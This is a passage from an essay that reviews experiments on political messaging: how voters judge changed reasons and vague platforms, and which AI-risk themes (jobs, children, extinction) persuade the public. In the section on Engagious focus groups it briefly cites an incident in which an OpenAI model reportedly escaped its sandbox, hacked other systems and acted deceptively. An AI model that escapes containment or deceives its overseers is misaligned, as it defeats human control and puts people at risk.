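After switching reasons, politicians who had started with a moral reason were seen as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started with a practical one. The evidence is much firmer for hypocrisy than for the other two judgments. Fritz reports in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that the difference in hypocrisy was statistically significant in 11 of the 15 experiments. The difference in effectiveness was significant in only 5 of 15, and the difference in support in 3 of the 5 that measured it. The effects were modest.

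People saw the politician as a hypocrite even when he appealed to the same moral value before and after changing his position. In one version, he first supported the death penalty because murderers deserve it and later opposed it because justice means never risking an innocent person's life. Those who agreed with his new position mostly saw him as a hypocrite too, though Fradera notes that they were slightly less harsh. He looked even worse when he dropped a moral position for a practical reason.

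This seems to conflict with the Swiss finding that people forgive a new position more easily when it comes with a new argument. The type of argument may explain the difference. Moving from one practical argument to another can look like learning, whereas moving from justice to cost suggests that the politician never cared much about justice. Nadler and colleagues did not say in their abstract which arguments their politician used, so this explanation is untested.

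Van Zant and Moore got a result that seems to contradict Kreps's. Their participants read about an executive who promised employees a raise and justified it either as fair or as a way to keep them productive and loyal. Unexpected economic trouble then made the raise impossible. Participants were less outraged when the executive had justified the raise as fair.

However, this executive still wanted to pay the raise and couldn't. Kreps and her colleagues also found that people were less negative about leaders who blamed circumstances beyond their control, according to Adams, who covered the research for the University of Utah. A personally transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, helped more, although people saw such a leader as courageous but still hypocritical. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) covers later research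 by Teeny, Lanzalotta and Petty that helps to explain the difference. They found that breaking with a moral position seems especially hypocritical because people don't expect it. It is much less surprising when a company can't afford something it promised.

If a campaign calls its testing bill a moral duty to children and then has to accept a weaker one, it is probably safer to say that it lacked the votes. Announcing that it now believes in the weaker bill would make it look more like the politicians in Kreps's research.

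The campaign's own supporters might also be less willing to accept a weaker bill. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 Americans, who read messages against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people, but moral ones made them see the issue in more moral terms, while non-moral ones made them see it in less moral terms. The researchers warn that seeing an issue in moral terms can make people less willing to compromise.

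The reason a speaker gives for a policy affects how much moral commitment listeners hear. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which people heard less of a moral stance in statements about good consequences than in statements about rights and duties, and slightly less than in statements with no justification. A speaker who says that testing will prevent accidents may therefore seem less morally committed than one who says that children have a right to safe products.

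Fritz doubts that leaders in real life are as constrained as Kreps's results imply. Participants read short statements, without the tone of voice, facial expression or long record that people normally use to judge whether someone is sincere. The same objection applies to nearly all the experiments on changing reasons.

### When two reasons lead to different policies

Listeners have better grounds to object to a change of reason in some cases than in others. Suppose a campaign wants a government to spend €100 million on insulating homes. It tells tenants that insulation will cut their heating bills, people worried about foreign suppliers that it will reduce gas imports, and environmentalists that it will lower emissions.

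Lower bills, fewer imports and lower emissions are compatible reasons for insulation, because a well-insulated home burns less gas. A tenant who finds the environmental leaflet has no grounds to expect a different law, though she may wonder why nobody mentioned emissions to her.

The reasons lead to different choices once the campaign has to decide which homes to insulate first. If each job costs €10,000, the money will cover 10,000 homes. Suppose insulation saves 7,500 kilowatt-hours of gas a year in a large old house and 2,000 in a small flat. Insulating only houses would save 75 million kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 20 million for only flats. Supporters who care mainly about imports or emissions should therefore start with the houses, but those who care about people who can't pay their bills may want to start with the flats, if the poorest tenants live there. They can all support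 the same law and still disagree about how to carry it out, so the tenant now has a practical reason to ask which leaflet the campaign meant.

Now suppose that parliament adds money for new boilers, and that the country mines its own coal. Coal boilers should qualify if the aim is to stop importing gas, but not if the aim is to cut emissions. The two reasons imply different policies, so the campaign can't satisfy both audiences however it words its leaflets.

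The distance between speaker and listener shows why this matters. Suppose a listener at *x* expects the campaign to fight for *p*₁ if it means the reason it gave her, and for *p*₂ if it means the reason it gave others. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that the other reason is the real one, her expected distance from the campaign is

(1 − *q*)·|*x* − *p*₁| + *q*·|*x* − *p*₂|.

An environmentalist might be at 10 on a scale from 0 (subsidise any boiler) to 10 (subsidise no boiler that burns fossil fuel). The emissions argument implies a policy at 10, and the imports argument implies one at, say, 4. While she has heard only about emissions, *q* and the distance are both 0. If she reads the leaflet about imports and decides that the two reasons are equally likely to be the real one, the distance rises to 0.5 × 6 = 3. When both reasons imply the same policy, *p*₁ equals *p*₂, and her doubts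 about the real reason can only affect her view of the campaign's honesty.

Feddersen found that Swiss parties' press releases mostly used economic arguments to support migration and arguments about crime to oppose it, so a party that switched from one to the other was usually hinting at a different policy. The SVP could switch without suggesting a change in policy because nearly all its arguments supported restriction.

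The insulation campaign could do something similar by writing its choice into the bill. A clause that excluded coal boilers would reassure the environmentalist whatever she thought of the campaign's motives, but it could lose the votes of people who only wanted to stop buying foreign gas.

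## Vague candidates against precise ones

The insulation campaign could avoid choosing between coal and gas. If it promised money for "suitable heating systems" without naming any, the environmentalist could picture a heat pump while the person worried about foreign gas pictured a coal boiler. Politicians often do this. Tomz and van Houweling point out that a vague platform helped Andrew Jackson win the presidency in 1828, and that Barack Obama won it in 2008 while remaining vague on key issues. Voters can often see that such a politician is leaving something out, so it's not obvious why they accept it.

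### The gamble on a vague candidate

In 1972 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle analysed a vague candidate as a lottery. A voter doesn't know which policy she will get, so she averages how much she would like or dislike each possible one, giving more weight to the more likely ones. That average is her expected utility from electing him. She doesn't need to do this for a precise candidate, because she knows what he intends to do.

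Suppose a voter is at 0 on the policy line. One candidate is at 2. The other says only that he is somewhere between 1 and 3, and she thinks 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. Both candidates are 2 away from her on average, so her choice depends on whether her dislike grows faster or slower as distance increases.

| How her dislike grows | Precise candidate at 2 | Vague candidate at 1, 2 or 3 | Vague candidate if she assumes he is at 1 |
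|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance | −4 | −4.67 | −1 |
| With the distance itself | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| With the square root of the distance | −1.41 | −1.38 | −1 |

If she squares the distance, she loses 5 points by ending up with 3 instead of 2, but gains only 3 by ending up with 1. She is risk-averse, so she picks the precise candidate. If she uses the distance itself, the possible gain and loss are equal. If she uses the square root, she could gain 0.41 points and lose only 0.32, so she picks the vague candidate. A voter who wants no AI rules at all might think this way if she finds a moderate law nearly as bad as a strict one.

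The last column describes an optimistic voter, who assumes the vague candidate's position is as close to hers as his words allow. She prefers him under all three rules, even if she hates risk.

Vagueness has no such appeal when the precise candidate already stands exactly where the voter does, because no other position could suit her better. If the voter and the precise candidate are both at 0, and the vague candidate is equally likely to be at −1, 0 or 1, the precise candidate scores 0 and the vague one scores −0.67 under every rule.

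Researchers have commonly assumed that voters are risk-averse, which would make vagueness a mistake for most candidates. But psychologists had found that people's choices depend on context. In *Context-Dependent Voting*, Callander and Wilson (2007) showed mathematically that voters who choose this way can come to prefer vague candidates, even if their dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from their own position. This result comes from a model, so it doesn't show how many real voters behave this way.

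### The experiment on government services

In August 2007, Tomz and van Houweling tested the effect of candidates' vagueness in a nationally representative online survey of 1,001 American adults. Respondents first gave their own view on government services such as health and education, choosing from seven options that ranged from a large increase to a large decrease. They then saw two candidates and said which one they preferred on this issue.

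The precise candidate chose one of the seven options. In the first pair, the vague candidate said either that the government should increase services or that it should decrease them, but not by how much, which left three options open. In a later pair, the vague candidate's range covered three options around the middle of the scale. Half of the respondents saw candidates labelled only with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat against a Republican. The researchers placed the candidates at random, so they could compare the choices of people who were closer to the precise candidate, closer to the middle of the vague candidate's range, or equally close to both.

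| Position of the candidates | Chose the vague candidate, no party labels | Chose the vague candidate, party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate one step closer | 22% | 24% |
| Tie: both centred on the same point | 32% | 50% |
| Tie: respondent midway between them | 64% | 62% |
| Vague candidate one step closer | 79% | 72% |
| Average of the two kinds of tie | 48% | 56% |

Proximity mattered far more than precision. Without party labels, 78% of respondents chose the precise candidate when he was one step closer, and 79% chose the vague candidate when he was the closer one. If people generally disliked vagueness, the second figure would have been clearly lower.

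The averages for ties also understate how much vagueness can hurt a candidate. The 48% for candidates without labels combines easy wins for vague candidates when the respondent stood between the two candidates with heavy losses when both candidates were centred on the same point.

Shepsle's theory alone can't explain that difference. A voter at 0 gets the same expected utility from a vague candidate who might be at 1, 2 or 3 whether his precise opponent is at 2 or at −2, so her attitude to risk should affect both kinds of tie equally.

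A more likely explanation is that she notices different things in the two cases. When two unlabelled candidates are centred on the same point, the only difference between them is that one has said exactly what he wants and the other hasn't. She may decide that the vague candidate is evasive, or hasn't thought about the question. The 32% is evidence that such judgements of character tend to go against vague candidates when policy gives voters no other reason to choose. When the candidates are on opposite sides of her, she has to decide whether she would rather have more services or fewer, and may pay less attention to how precisely each man answered. She might also read "increase services" as a small increase, which would make the vague candidate seem closer.

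Risk aversion probably explains part of the low figure. Across the experiment without labels, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. Even if every respondent had been risk-averse, removing that effect would raise the 32% only to about 41%. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 points.

Tomz and van Houweling are cautious about the 32%. They tried to describe vagueness neutrally, but respondents may have read the side-by-side comparison of two otherwise identical candidates as a criticism of the vague one. The two kinds of tie also involved somewhat different respondents, because only those with fairly central views could be midway between the candidates.

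But some people seem to like vagueness for its own sake. When the respondent, the precise candidate and the centre of the vague candidate's range were all at the same point, neither a taste for risk nor optimism was a reason to pick the vague candidate, but 25% still did when there were no party labels. Tomz and van Houweling found in other research that the rate of simple mistakes was about 15%, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these choices. They suggest that some voters take an imprecise answer as a sign of flexibility.

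Tomz and van Houweling also compared each respondent's choices across pairs. They replaced the vague candidate with a precise one at the centre of his range and asked the respondent to choose again. Without labels, being vague gained a candidate 0.8% of the vote, which could easily be chance. The comparison left out the unlabelled ties in which both candidates shared a centre, because replacing the vague candidate there would have produced two identical candidates. Vagueness did worst in those ties, so the result is weaker support than it appears for the view that vagueness is harmless.

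AI groups could face a similar situation. Suppose two organisations want outside inspectors to test powerful AI systems, but only one says which systems it means. A legislator comparing their proposals may not see much difference in policy, but she will notice which organisation was specific.

### Why party labels help

Party labels raised the vague candidate's share from 32% to 50% when both candidates were centred on the same point. The labels gave people another reason to choose, which can explain part of the rise. A Democrat, for example, could pick the Democratic candidate whether that candidate was vague or precise.

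But the labels also changed what people thought a vague candidate meant. Respondents saw a candidate with a three-option range and guessed which option he would take. On average, they placed a candidate from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of his range, and one from the other party 0.11 steps further away, though the second difference could be due to chance. Without labels, they guessed about right.

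A shift of only 0.32 steps can reverse a cautious voter's choice. The voter at 0 who squares distances gets a utility of −4 from the precise candidate. If she thinks her party's vague candidate has a 49% chance of being at 1, a 34% chance of being at 2 and a 17% chance of being at 3, his expected position is 1.68 instead of 2. Her expected utility from him is then −(0.49 × 1 + 0.34 × 4 + 0.17 × 9) = −3.38, so she prefers him, although she dislikes risk as much as before.

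Comparing each person's choices showed the same imbalance. Among members of a candidate's own party, 14 people chose his opponent when both candidates were precise, and 7 of them switched to him when he was vague. Only 1 of the 100 who had chosen him switched away. This was a net gain of 5.3 percentage points, though it depends on the choices of eight people. Among members of the other party, vagueness won him 4 people and lost him 4.

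Voters seem to interpret vague positions favorably when they already trust the candidate. A nonpartisan AI group can't count on that trust, so the results without party labels are a better guide to how strangers will respond to it. A Republican group speaking to Republicans might get more benefit of the doubt.

The vagueness in the experiment was fairly realistic. Tomz and van Houweling analysed 429 statements about future tax policy from the 2007–2008 presidential and vice-presidential debates. On a similar seven-point scale, 48% of the statements gave a single position, 41% left three positions open, and fewer than 1% gave no direction. The experiment's results therefore apply best to politicians who say which direction they want to go but not how far.

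### Broad appeals by European parties

Most European voters choose from several parties, so someone who dislikes one party's vague answer can often find a clear one from another party with similar views. One might therefore expect vagueness to do worse there.

Somer-Topcu (2014), in *Everything to Everyone*, found that a party can benefit from trying to convince groups with different views that it would represent each of them best. This strategy is broader than vagueness. In 1998, for instance, Germany's Social Democrats campaigned with both their left-wing chairman, Oskar Lafontaine, and their moderate candidate for chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. Before the 2001 election, the Danish Liberal Party moved towards the centre on welfare and to the right on immigration. The Danish party's positions could be perfectly clear on each issue, so its strategy differs from giving a vague answer. It also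 differs from making a single appeal to almost everyone, such as Williams's promise to the middle class.

Somer-Topcu found, using election surveys from nine Western European countries, that parties gained votes when they broadened their appeal. Voters also saw these parties as closer to their own views than the parties were, much as American partisans did with vague candidates from their own side.

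She measured a broad appeal by how much voters disagreed about where a party stood. This captures the result a party wants but doesn't show how the party achieved it. Voters may disagree because the party was vague, because it sent mixed messages, or because some of them weren't paying attention. Cause and effect could also be reversed. A party with a popular new leader may attract people with very different views, who then convince themselves that it agrees with them.

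Somer-Topcu recognised that the strategy could fail if voters heard messages meant for others. A politician from Germany's Free Democrats told her that a party might lose its strong supporters without gaining new ones, because the general public "won't believe you that you really do it from your heart." Small parties with a distinctive cause may be especially vulnerable. In *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone*, Bergman and Efe (2025) warn that ethnic and regional parties face electoral risks when they take on a more diverse set of issues.

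Lo, Proksch and Slapin (2014), in *Ideological Clarity in Multi-Party Competition*, measured parties' clarity using election manifestos from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. They estimated each party's position from its choice of words, then measured how much its word counts varied around what that position would predict.

Lo and colleagues give an example with four words. A left-wing party uses "jobs" and "equal" often, and a right-wing party uses "taxes" and "individual" often. A clear centrist party uses each of the four words five times. Another party uses "jobs" and "taxes" ten times each and never mentions "equal" or "individual." These last two parties are both centrist on average, but the one that uses only two of the words has a more uneven vocabulary, which Lo and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity. As a check, they built pairs of mock manifestos and asked political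 scientists which one contained more internal disagreement. Fifteen of the 18 who replied picked the one designed to be more ambiguous.

Across 86 cases, the effect of ambiguity on a party's vote share depended on whether the party was moving towards or away from the centre. When an opposition party moved a long way towards the centre and also became much more ambiguous, its predicted vote share rose by 5.2 percentage points. If it became much clearer with the same move, the predicted gain was only 0.3 points. The pattern reversed for parties moving away from the centre, which were predicted to lose 3.9 points if they became more ambiguous and gain 2.6 if they became clearer.

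These predictions depend heavily on the statistical model, since few parties can have made such large changes in both position and clarity at once. If the two kinds of change were unrelated and followed a bell curve, only about two of the 86 cases would fall into each combination of large changes. A simpler version of the analysis recorded only whether parties became more or less ambiguous, not by how much. In that version, parties moving to the centre gained less than a point from becoming more ambiguous, which could easily be chance. Parties moving outwards lost about 4.5 points from it.

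The evidence that ambiguity hurts parties moving away from the centre is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps parties moving towards the centre. Lo and colleagues suggest that voters at the extremes may see ambiguity as weakness or a lack of commitment. A complete ban on advanced AI systems is far from the centre of most debates, so a group that calls for one but is vague about it could put off its most likely supporters.

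Researchers also use "ambiguity" for different kinds of behaviour. Praprotnik and Ennser-Jedenastik distinguish between parties that send varied signals about their position and parties whose statements don't commit them to any action or outcome. The manifesto measure can capture both. Voters probably tolerate both better than a reversal. In *The Space Between*, Shin and Williams describe experiments by Nasr in which vague and mixed messages did much better than flip-flopping or attacking other parties.

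In surveys from many countries, Shin and Williams found that ambiguity generally made a party seem closer to voters who could distinguish it from its rivals, but it made the party seem further away to voters who thought the parties had similar positions. An AI safety group that asks only for "responsible AI" could have this problem, because any technology company can say the same.

### Issues that voters care about

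People may accept a vague answer on an issue that barely interests them but want a clear one on an issue they care about. A voter who has never thought about factory farming has little reason to study a candidate's wording on it, but an animal rights activist will notice if the candidate avoids the question.

*Too Important to Ignore* (2022), a conference paper, tested this with 1,869 Dutch adults in March 2021. Respondents had 36 credits to use on votes for or against six policies, including admitting more refugees and raising the minimum wage. One vote on a policy used 1 credit, two used 4 and five used 25, so respondents couldn't express strong preferences on all six. They then compared ten pairs of fictional candidates from real Dutch parties. Each candidate supported, opposed or was vague about each policy.

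On policies that respondents spent no credits on, vague candidates did almost as well as candidates who agreed with the respondent. On the policies respondents cared about most, vague candidates did clearly worse than those who agreed, though still better than those who disagreed.

A politician can't agree with everybody, so the paper works out how large a majority has to be before taking its side beats being vague. Let *A* be the chance that a voter picks a candidate who agrees with her, *D* the chance that she picks one who disagrees, and *V* the chance that she picks a vague one. Taking the majority's side is better once the share of voters in the majority exceeds

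(*V* − *D*)/(*A* − *D*).

Suppose that on a minor issue *A* is 52%, *V* is 51% and *D* is 47%. The majority must then exceed 4/5, or 80%. On a major issue, *A* might be 65%, *V* 51.5% and *D* 35%, which lowers the threshold to 16.5/30, or 55%. These inputs are invented, but the thresholds match the experiment's estimates for the least and most important issues.

According to the paper, vagueness fails when an issue becomes important, but a threshold of 55% means that a candidate still does better by staying vague if the public is almost evenly split. Based on the Dutch sample's opinions, it estimates that a party seeking votes from everyone should be vague about immigration, factory farming and a referendum on EU membership, but clear about climate change, the minimum wage and whether schools may denounce being gay.

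Only about a quarter of the difference between vague and agreeing candidates came from respondents' impression that the vague ones held views further from their own. The paper attributes the rest to a direct dislike of unclear answers, which again looks like a character judgement. But the researcher didn't randomly assign that impression, so this split is less certain than the overall result. The experiment also couldn't assign how much people cared, so those who spent many credits on refugees may have differed in other ways from those who spent none.

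Real parties show a similar pattern. Han's *Who refuses ambiguity* (2021) combined data on party positions in Western Europe with surveys of voters. A party's ambiguity about an issue was associated with weaker support among voters who considered the issue important, and was unrelated to support among those who didn't.

Older American evidence suggests the opposite. Campbell's *The electoral consequences of issue ambiguity* found that winners of the presidential elections from 1968 to 1980 were somewhat less likely than losers to hold clear positions on issues that mattered to the public. That could be because important issues often divide voters, and the Dutch results suggest that candidates should stay vague when opinion is evenly split. The study also covers only four elections, and the candidates differed in much more than clarity.

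Basu and Knowles (2025), in *The revelation incentive for issue engagement in campaigns*, argue that even a party with a minority view can gain by publicising it. Voters who share the view and care about the issue will be less inclined to support the party if they don't know its position. The model assumes that voters are averse to ambiguity, meaning they dislike gambles whose odds they don't know. An extreme case would be a voter who hears "somewhere between 1 and 3" and prepares for 3, the opposite of the optimist in the earlier example. The model doesn't test whether voters think like this, but it explains why silence may be riskier for a small campaign than for a large party with many loyal supporters.

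### Kamala Harris and private health insurance

Harris's position on health care in the 2020 Democratic primary is a good test because she was vague about an issue that mattered a lot to her party. At a debate in June 2019, she indicated that she would abolish private health insurance. The next day, she said she had misunderstood the question.

*How ambiguity on healthcare may have cost Kamala Harris* (Simas 2021) describes a September experiment with 970 Democrats. All of them read real statements by Joe Biden opposing Medicare for All, a government insurance plan, and by Elizabeth Warren supporting it. Half also read a statement in which Harris clearly supported the plan, and the other half read an ambiguous statement from her. They then chose among the three candidates.

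Among Democrats who disliked risk and wanted to keep private insurance, the ambiguous statement raised the predicted probability of choosing Harris from 11% to 43%. Among those who were more willing to take risks and wanted a government plan, it raised the probability of choosing Warren from 48% to 61%. These voters could get the policy they wanted from Warren without a gamble, and according to Shepsle's theory, vagueness shouldn't work in that situation.

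The theory explains the people Harris won over less well. Biden offered the certainty of keeping private insurance, so a cautious voter who cared only about that issue should have chosen him. Many of the 43% presumably liked Harris for other reasons, and the ambiguous statement removed a reason to reject her.

Simas thinks the damage probably outweighed the gain, because more than 80% of Democrats believed that the government had a responsibility to ensure health coverage. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since someone can believe this and still want to keep her private insurance. The journal article, *Medicare for All, Some, or None* (2021), concludes more cautiously that ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over Biden and Warren. Ambiguity also narrowed her lead over Donald Trump in Democrats' ratings by more than 10 points, though not enough to make them prefer him.

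Tomz and van Houweling's vague candidates had only one opponent, and many respondents disagreed with him. Harris had an opponent on each side, and both took clear positions. An AI group that won't say whether it wants a ban or inspections may be in Harris's situation if one ally openly demands the ban and another openly asks for inspections.

### Vague policies and unstated motives

The experiments varied how precisely candidates described what they would do, but not whether candidates gave their real reasons, and respondents never discovered a reason that a candidate had left out. So none of this research shows what happens when a group states its policy clearly but doesn't disclose its motive.

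A voter who reads that a candidate would increase services "but did not say how much" can see what is missing and decide whether to take the risk. But a parent who reads a leaflet about chatbots and children sees a complete argument for a complete bill, so she has no reason to suspect that the group's founders worry mainly about extinction and can't allow for it. If she learns this later, she will probably react more like someone who has discovered a leader's private motive than like someone choosing a vague candidate. The vague candidates' success in about half of the ties is therefore no evidence that a group can safely keep quiet about extinction.

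A hidden motive would matter more if a clause were vague, much as the insulation campaign's motive mattered once the campaign had to decide which boilers qualified. If the AI testing bill covers "powerful systems" and lets a regulator define them, a parent who learns that the group is worried about extinction may guess that it will push for a definition that excludes the chatbot on her son's phone.

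## Tests of AI risk messages about jobs, children and extinction

A group that talks to parents about chatbots and to nationalists about China could lose support if each audience finds out what the other was told. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much more support the group wins with separate messages than with a single message for everyone.

That gain can be zero even when audiences react very differently. Suppose a leaflet about chatbots raises support for an AI testing bill by 9 points among parents and 4 among everyone else, while a leaflet about layoffs raises it by 5 and 3 points. Parents respond to the chatbot leaflet more than twice as strongly as other people do, but it works better than the layoffs leaflet for both audiences, so the group should send it to everybody.

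Now suppose the layoffs leaflet gains 6 points among non-parents instead of 3. Sending everybody the chatbot leaflet still gains (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 points on average, while sending each half its better leaflet gains (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. Tailoring adds 1 point, and only because a different leaflet works better in each half. Campaigners therefore need to know whether different audiences would rank the AI arguments differently, not just that parents care more than other people about chatbots.

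### A ranking of 18 messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction).

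The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18. The method stops people from giving every message a high rating. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero. Respondents answered almost 16,000 questions, so each message came up about 3,500 times, and chance probably had little influence on the overall ranking.

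Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

Messages about children were also the second choice of people who aren't parents, so a campaign that makes its child safety argument only to parents keeps one of its best arguments from most of its audience. Non-parents may worry about nieces and nephews, or may think that children deserve protection. The second explanation would fit the British finding that people welcome appeals to groups they don't belong to when they think those groups deserve more.

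Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and women liked messages about children more than men did. But Trump voters can like weapons messages more than Harris voters and still find jobs messages more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concrete themes such as jobs and children beat abstract ones in every demographic group. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

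MaxDiff respondents have to pick a best and a worst message from every set, so the resulting ranking can't show whether any of the messages changed anyone's mind. The order could be the same whether the jobs messages would raise support for a bill by 10 points and the extinction messages by 8, or the jobs messages would raise it by 2 and the extinction messages would lower it by 3.

Respondents also had to predict what would move them to act, and people are not always good at this. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI systems, separates how persuasive people find a message from how much it changes their attitudes, because earlier research found that the two can differ. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The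 winning theme may therefore produce fewer petition signatures than its score suggests.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaign might say. In one mental health message, a user says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Extinction came last, but that result also depends on three messages, and somebody might write a better one. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI rules, and they say the results support their view that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public. The ranking would be more convincing if people who favour talking about extinction had written the extinction messages.

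The test also could not detect a penalty for saying different things to different people, because no respondent learned that one organisation was sending jobs messages to workers and extinction messages to people who worry about advanced AI. If the random draws were even, a typical respondent saw both kinds of message together on about four of the 15 screens.

### Randomised tests

Researchers can measure a message's effect more directly by randomly assigning people different risks to read about. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed such an experiment in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund. It ran a trial in Britain with 3,467 adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored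 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index is hard to interpret because the post doesn't report how many people signed the petition after reading about each harm. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If 29% signed after reading about the environment and 25% after reading about extinction, the gap would matter much less than the scores of 100 and 14 suggest. The post is also a second-hand account, and some of its figures conflict with other sources. It reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same foundation's research, describe this concern as steady at around 60%.

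Jobs were a much better theme than extinction in both the British and American tests. Neither test shows whether children or the environment would do better, because the American one didn't rank environmental messages and the British one didn't cover children's use of AI companions. Opponents of regulation can also use the environment as an argument. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered American experiment with 2,142 people, found that a positive message about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology.

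Campaigners can't rely on opinion polls to pick a theme, because people don't always act on the risks that worry them most. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but jobs scored well ahead of relationships in the British trial.

Much larger experiments have tested job messages, but with a partisan aim. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises tests of more than 1,000 social media videos. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the example script, a speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The results can't separate the effect of the warning from that of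 the promises, which an AI safety group couldn't make.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. The experiments may still accurately measure how such a video affects voters, but they don't show that a truthful version would have the same effect. A group that needs Republican votes might not want the video anyway, since it helped Democrats in the experiments.

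The same slides include an example of how mentioning AI can affect people's answers. 56% of respondents worried that they or a family member would lose a job because of AI in the next year, but only 52% worried that one of them would lose a job for any reason in that time.

The extinction argument may still persuade some people, despite its low scores. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk on the subject, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. People who had known the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But people who attend a Harvard science talk aren't typical, and without a comparison group, it's unclear how many gave higher estimates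 out of politeness to the speaker.

Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to distract people from other harms. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. So a group could probably discuss both in one message without weakening its case about jobs or children.

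### One script for conservatives and liberals

Engagious, a research firm, tested a message that combined nearly all the arguments. In July and August 2026, it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with all four groups:

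- current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children;
- a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception;
- future catastrophes, including AI becoming a threat to humanity by itself;
- specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

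To make catastrophe believable, the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the escaped model, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. In these groups, both conservatives and liberals took the danger of a future catastrophe seriously.

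If this result is right, it casts some doubt on Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that extinction ranked poorly partly because people avoid thinking about death. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. If avoidance were the main problem, a more realistic danger should have made people turn away even more. The focus groups fit better with the simpler explanation that many people hadn't believed the extinction argument until they heard about a similar real event. The ranking of 18 messages predates the incident, so extinction might do better in a new test.

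Engagious had no control groups, and its summary gives no dial scores. It also changed more than the incident in the script for the second round, which took place two to three weeks after the first. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, or the August participants might have been easier to convince. Everyone heard the four parts in the same order, so the results can't show that the sequence matters.

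In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that only wants people to agree with its bill may not need the extinction argument. But agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy, and the argument might still affect how much priority people give the bill or how strict they want it to be.

Conservatives and liberals still reacted differently to some details. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific rules to general calls for "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Conservatives were also more concerned about China gaining control of advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. A speaker can answer all these concerns in one speech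 by naming the rules, explaining who will enforce them and proposing an international agreement.

### What tailoring gains in experiments

The best evidence in favour of tailoring comes from Tappin and colleagues, whose tailored messages beat the single best message by roughly 70% on policy issues. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to predict which advertisements would persuade which kinds of people, then tested its choices on more than 5,000 new participants. Some saw the advertisement the model chose for them, while others saw the best overall advertisement or a random one.

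Knowing one characteristic, such as a person's party, was enough to get the full benefit, and adding up to three more did not help. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies, so an AI group cannot simply apply the 70% figure to its own messages.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. Some participants read a short message that the language model GPT-4 wrote based on up to nine facts about them, such as age and party. Others read a message written for somebody with different characteristics, or a general message written without personal data. The table gives the increase in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who read no persuasive message.

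| Issue | Written for the reader | Written for someone different | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
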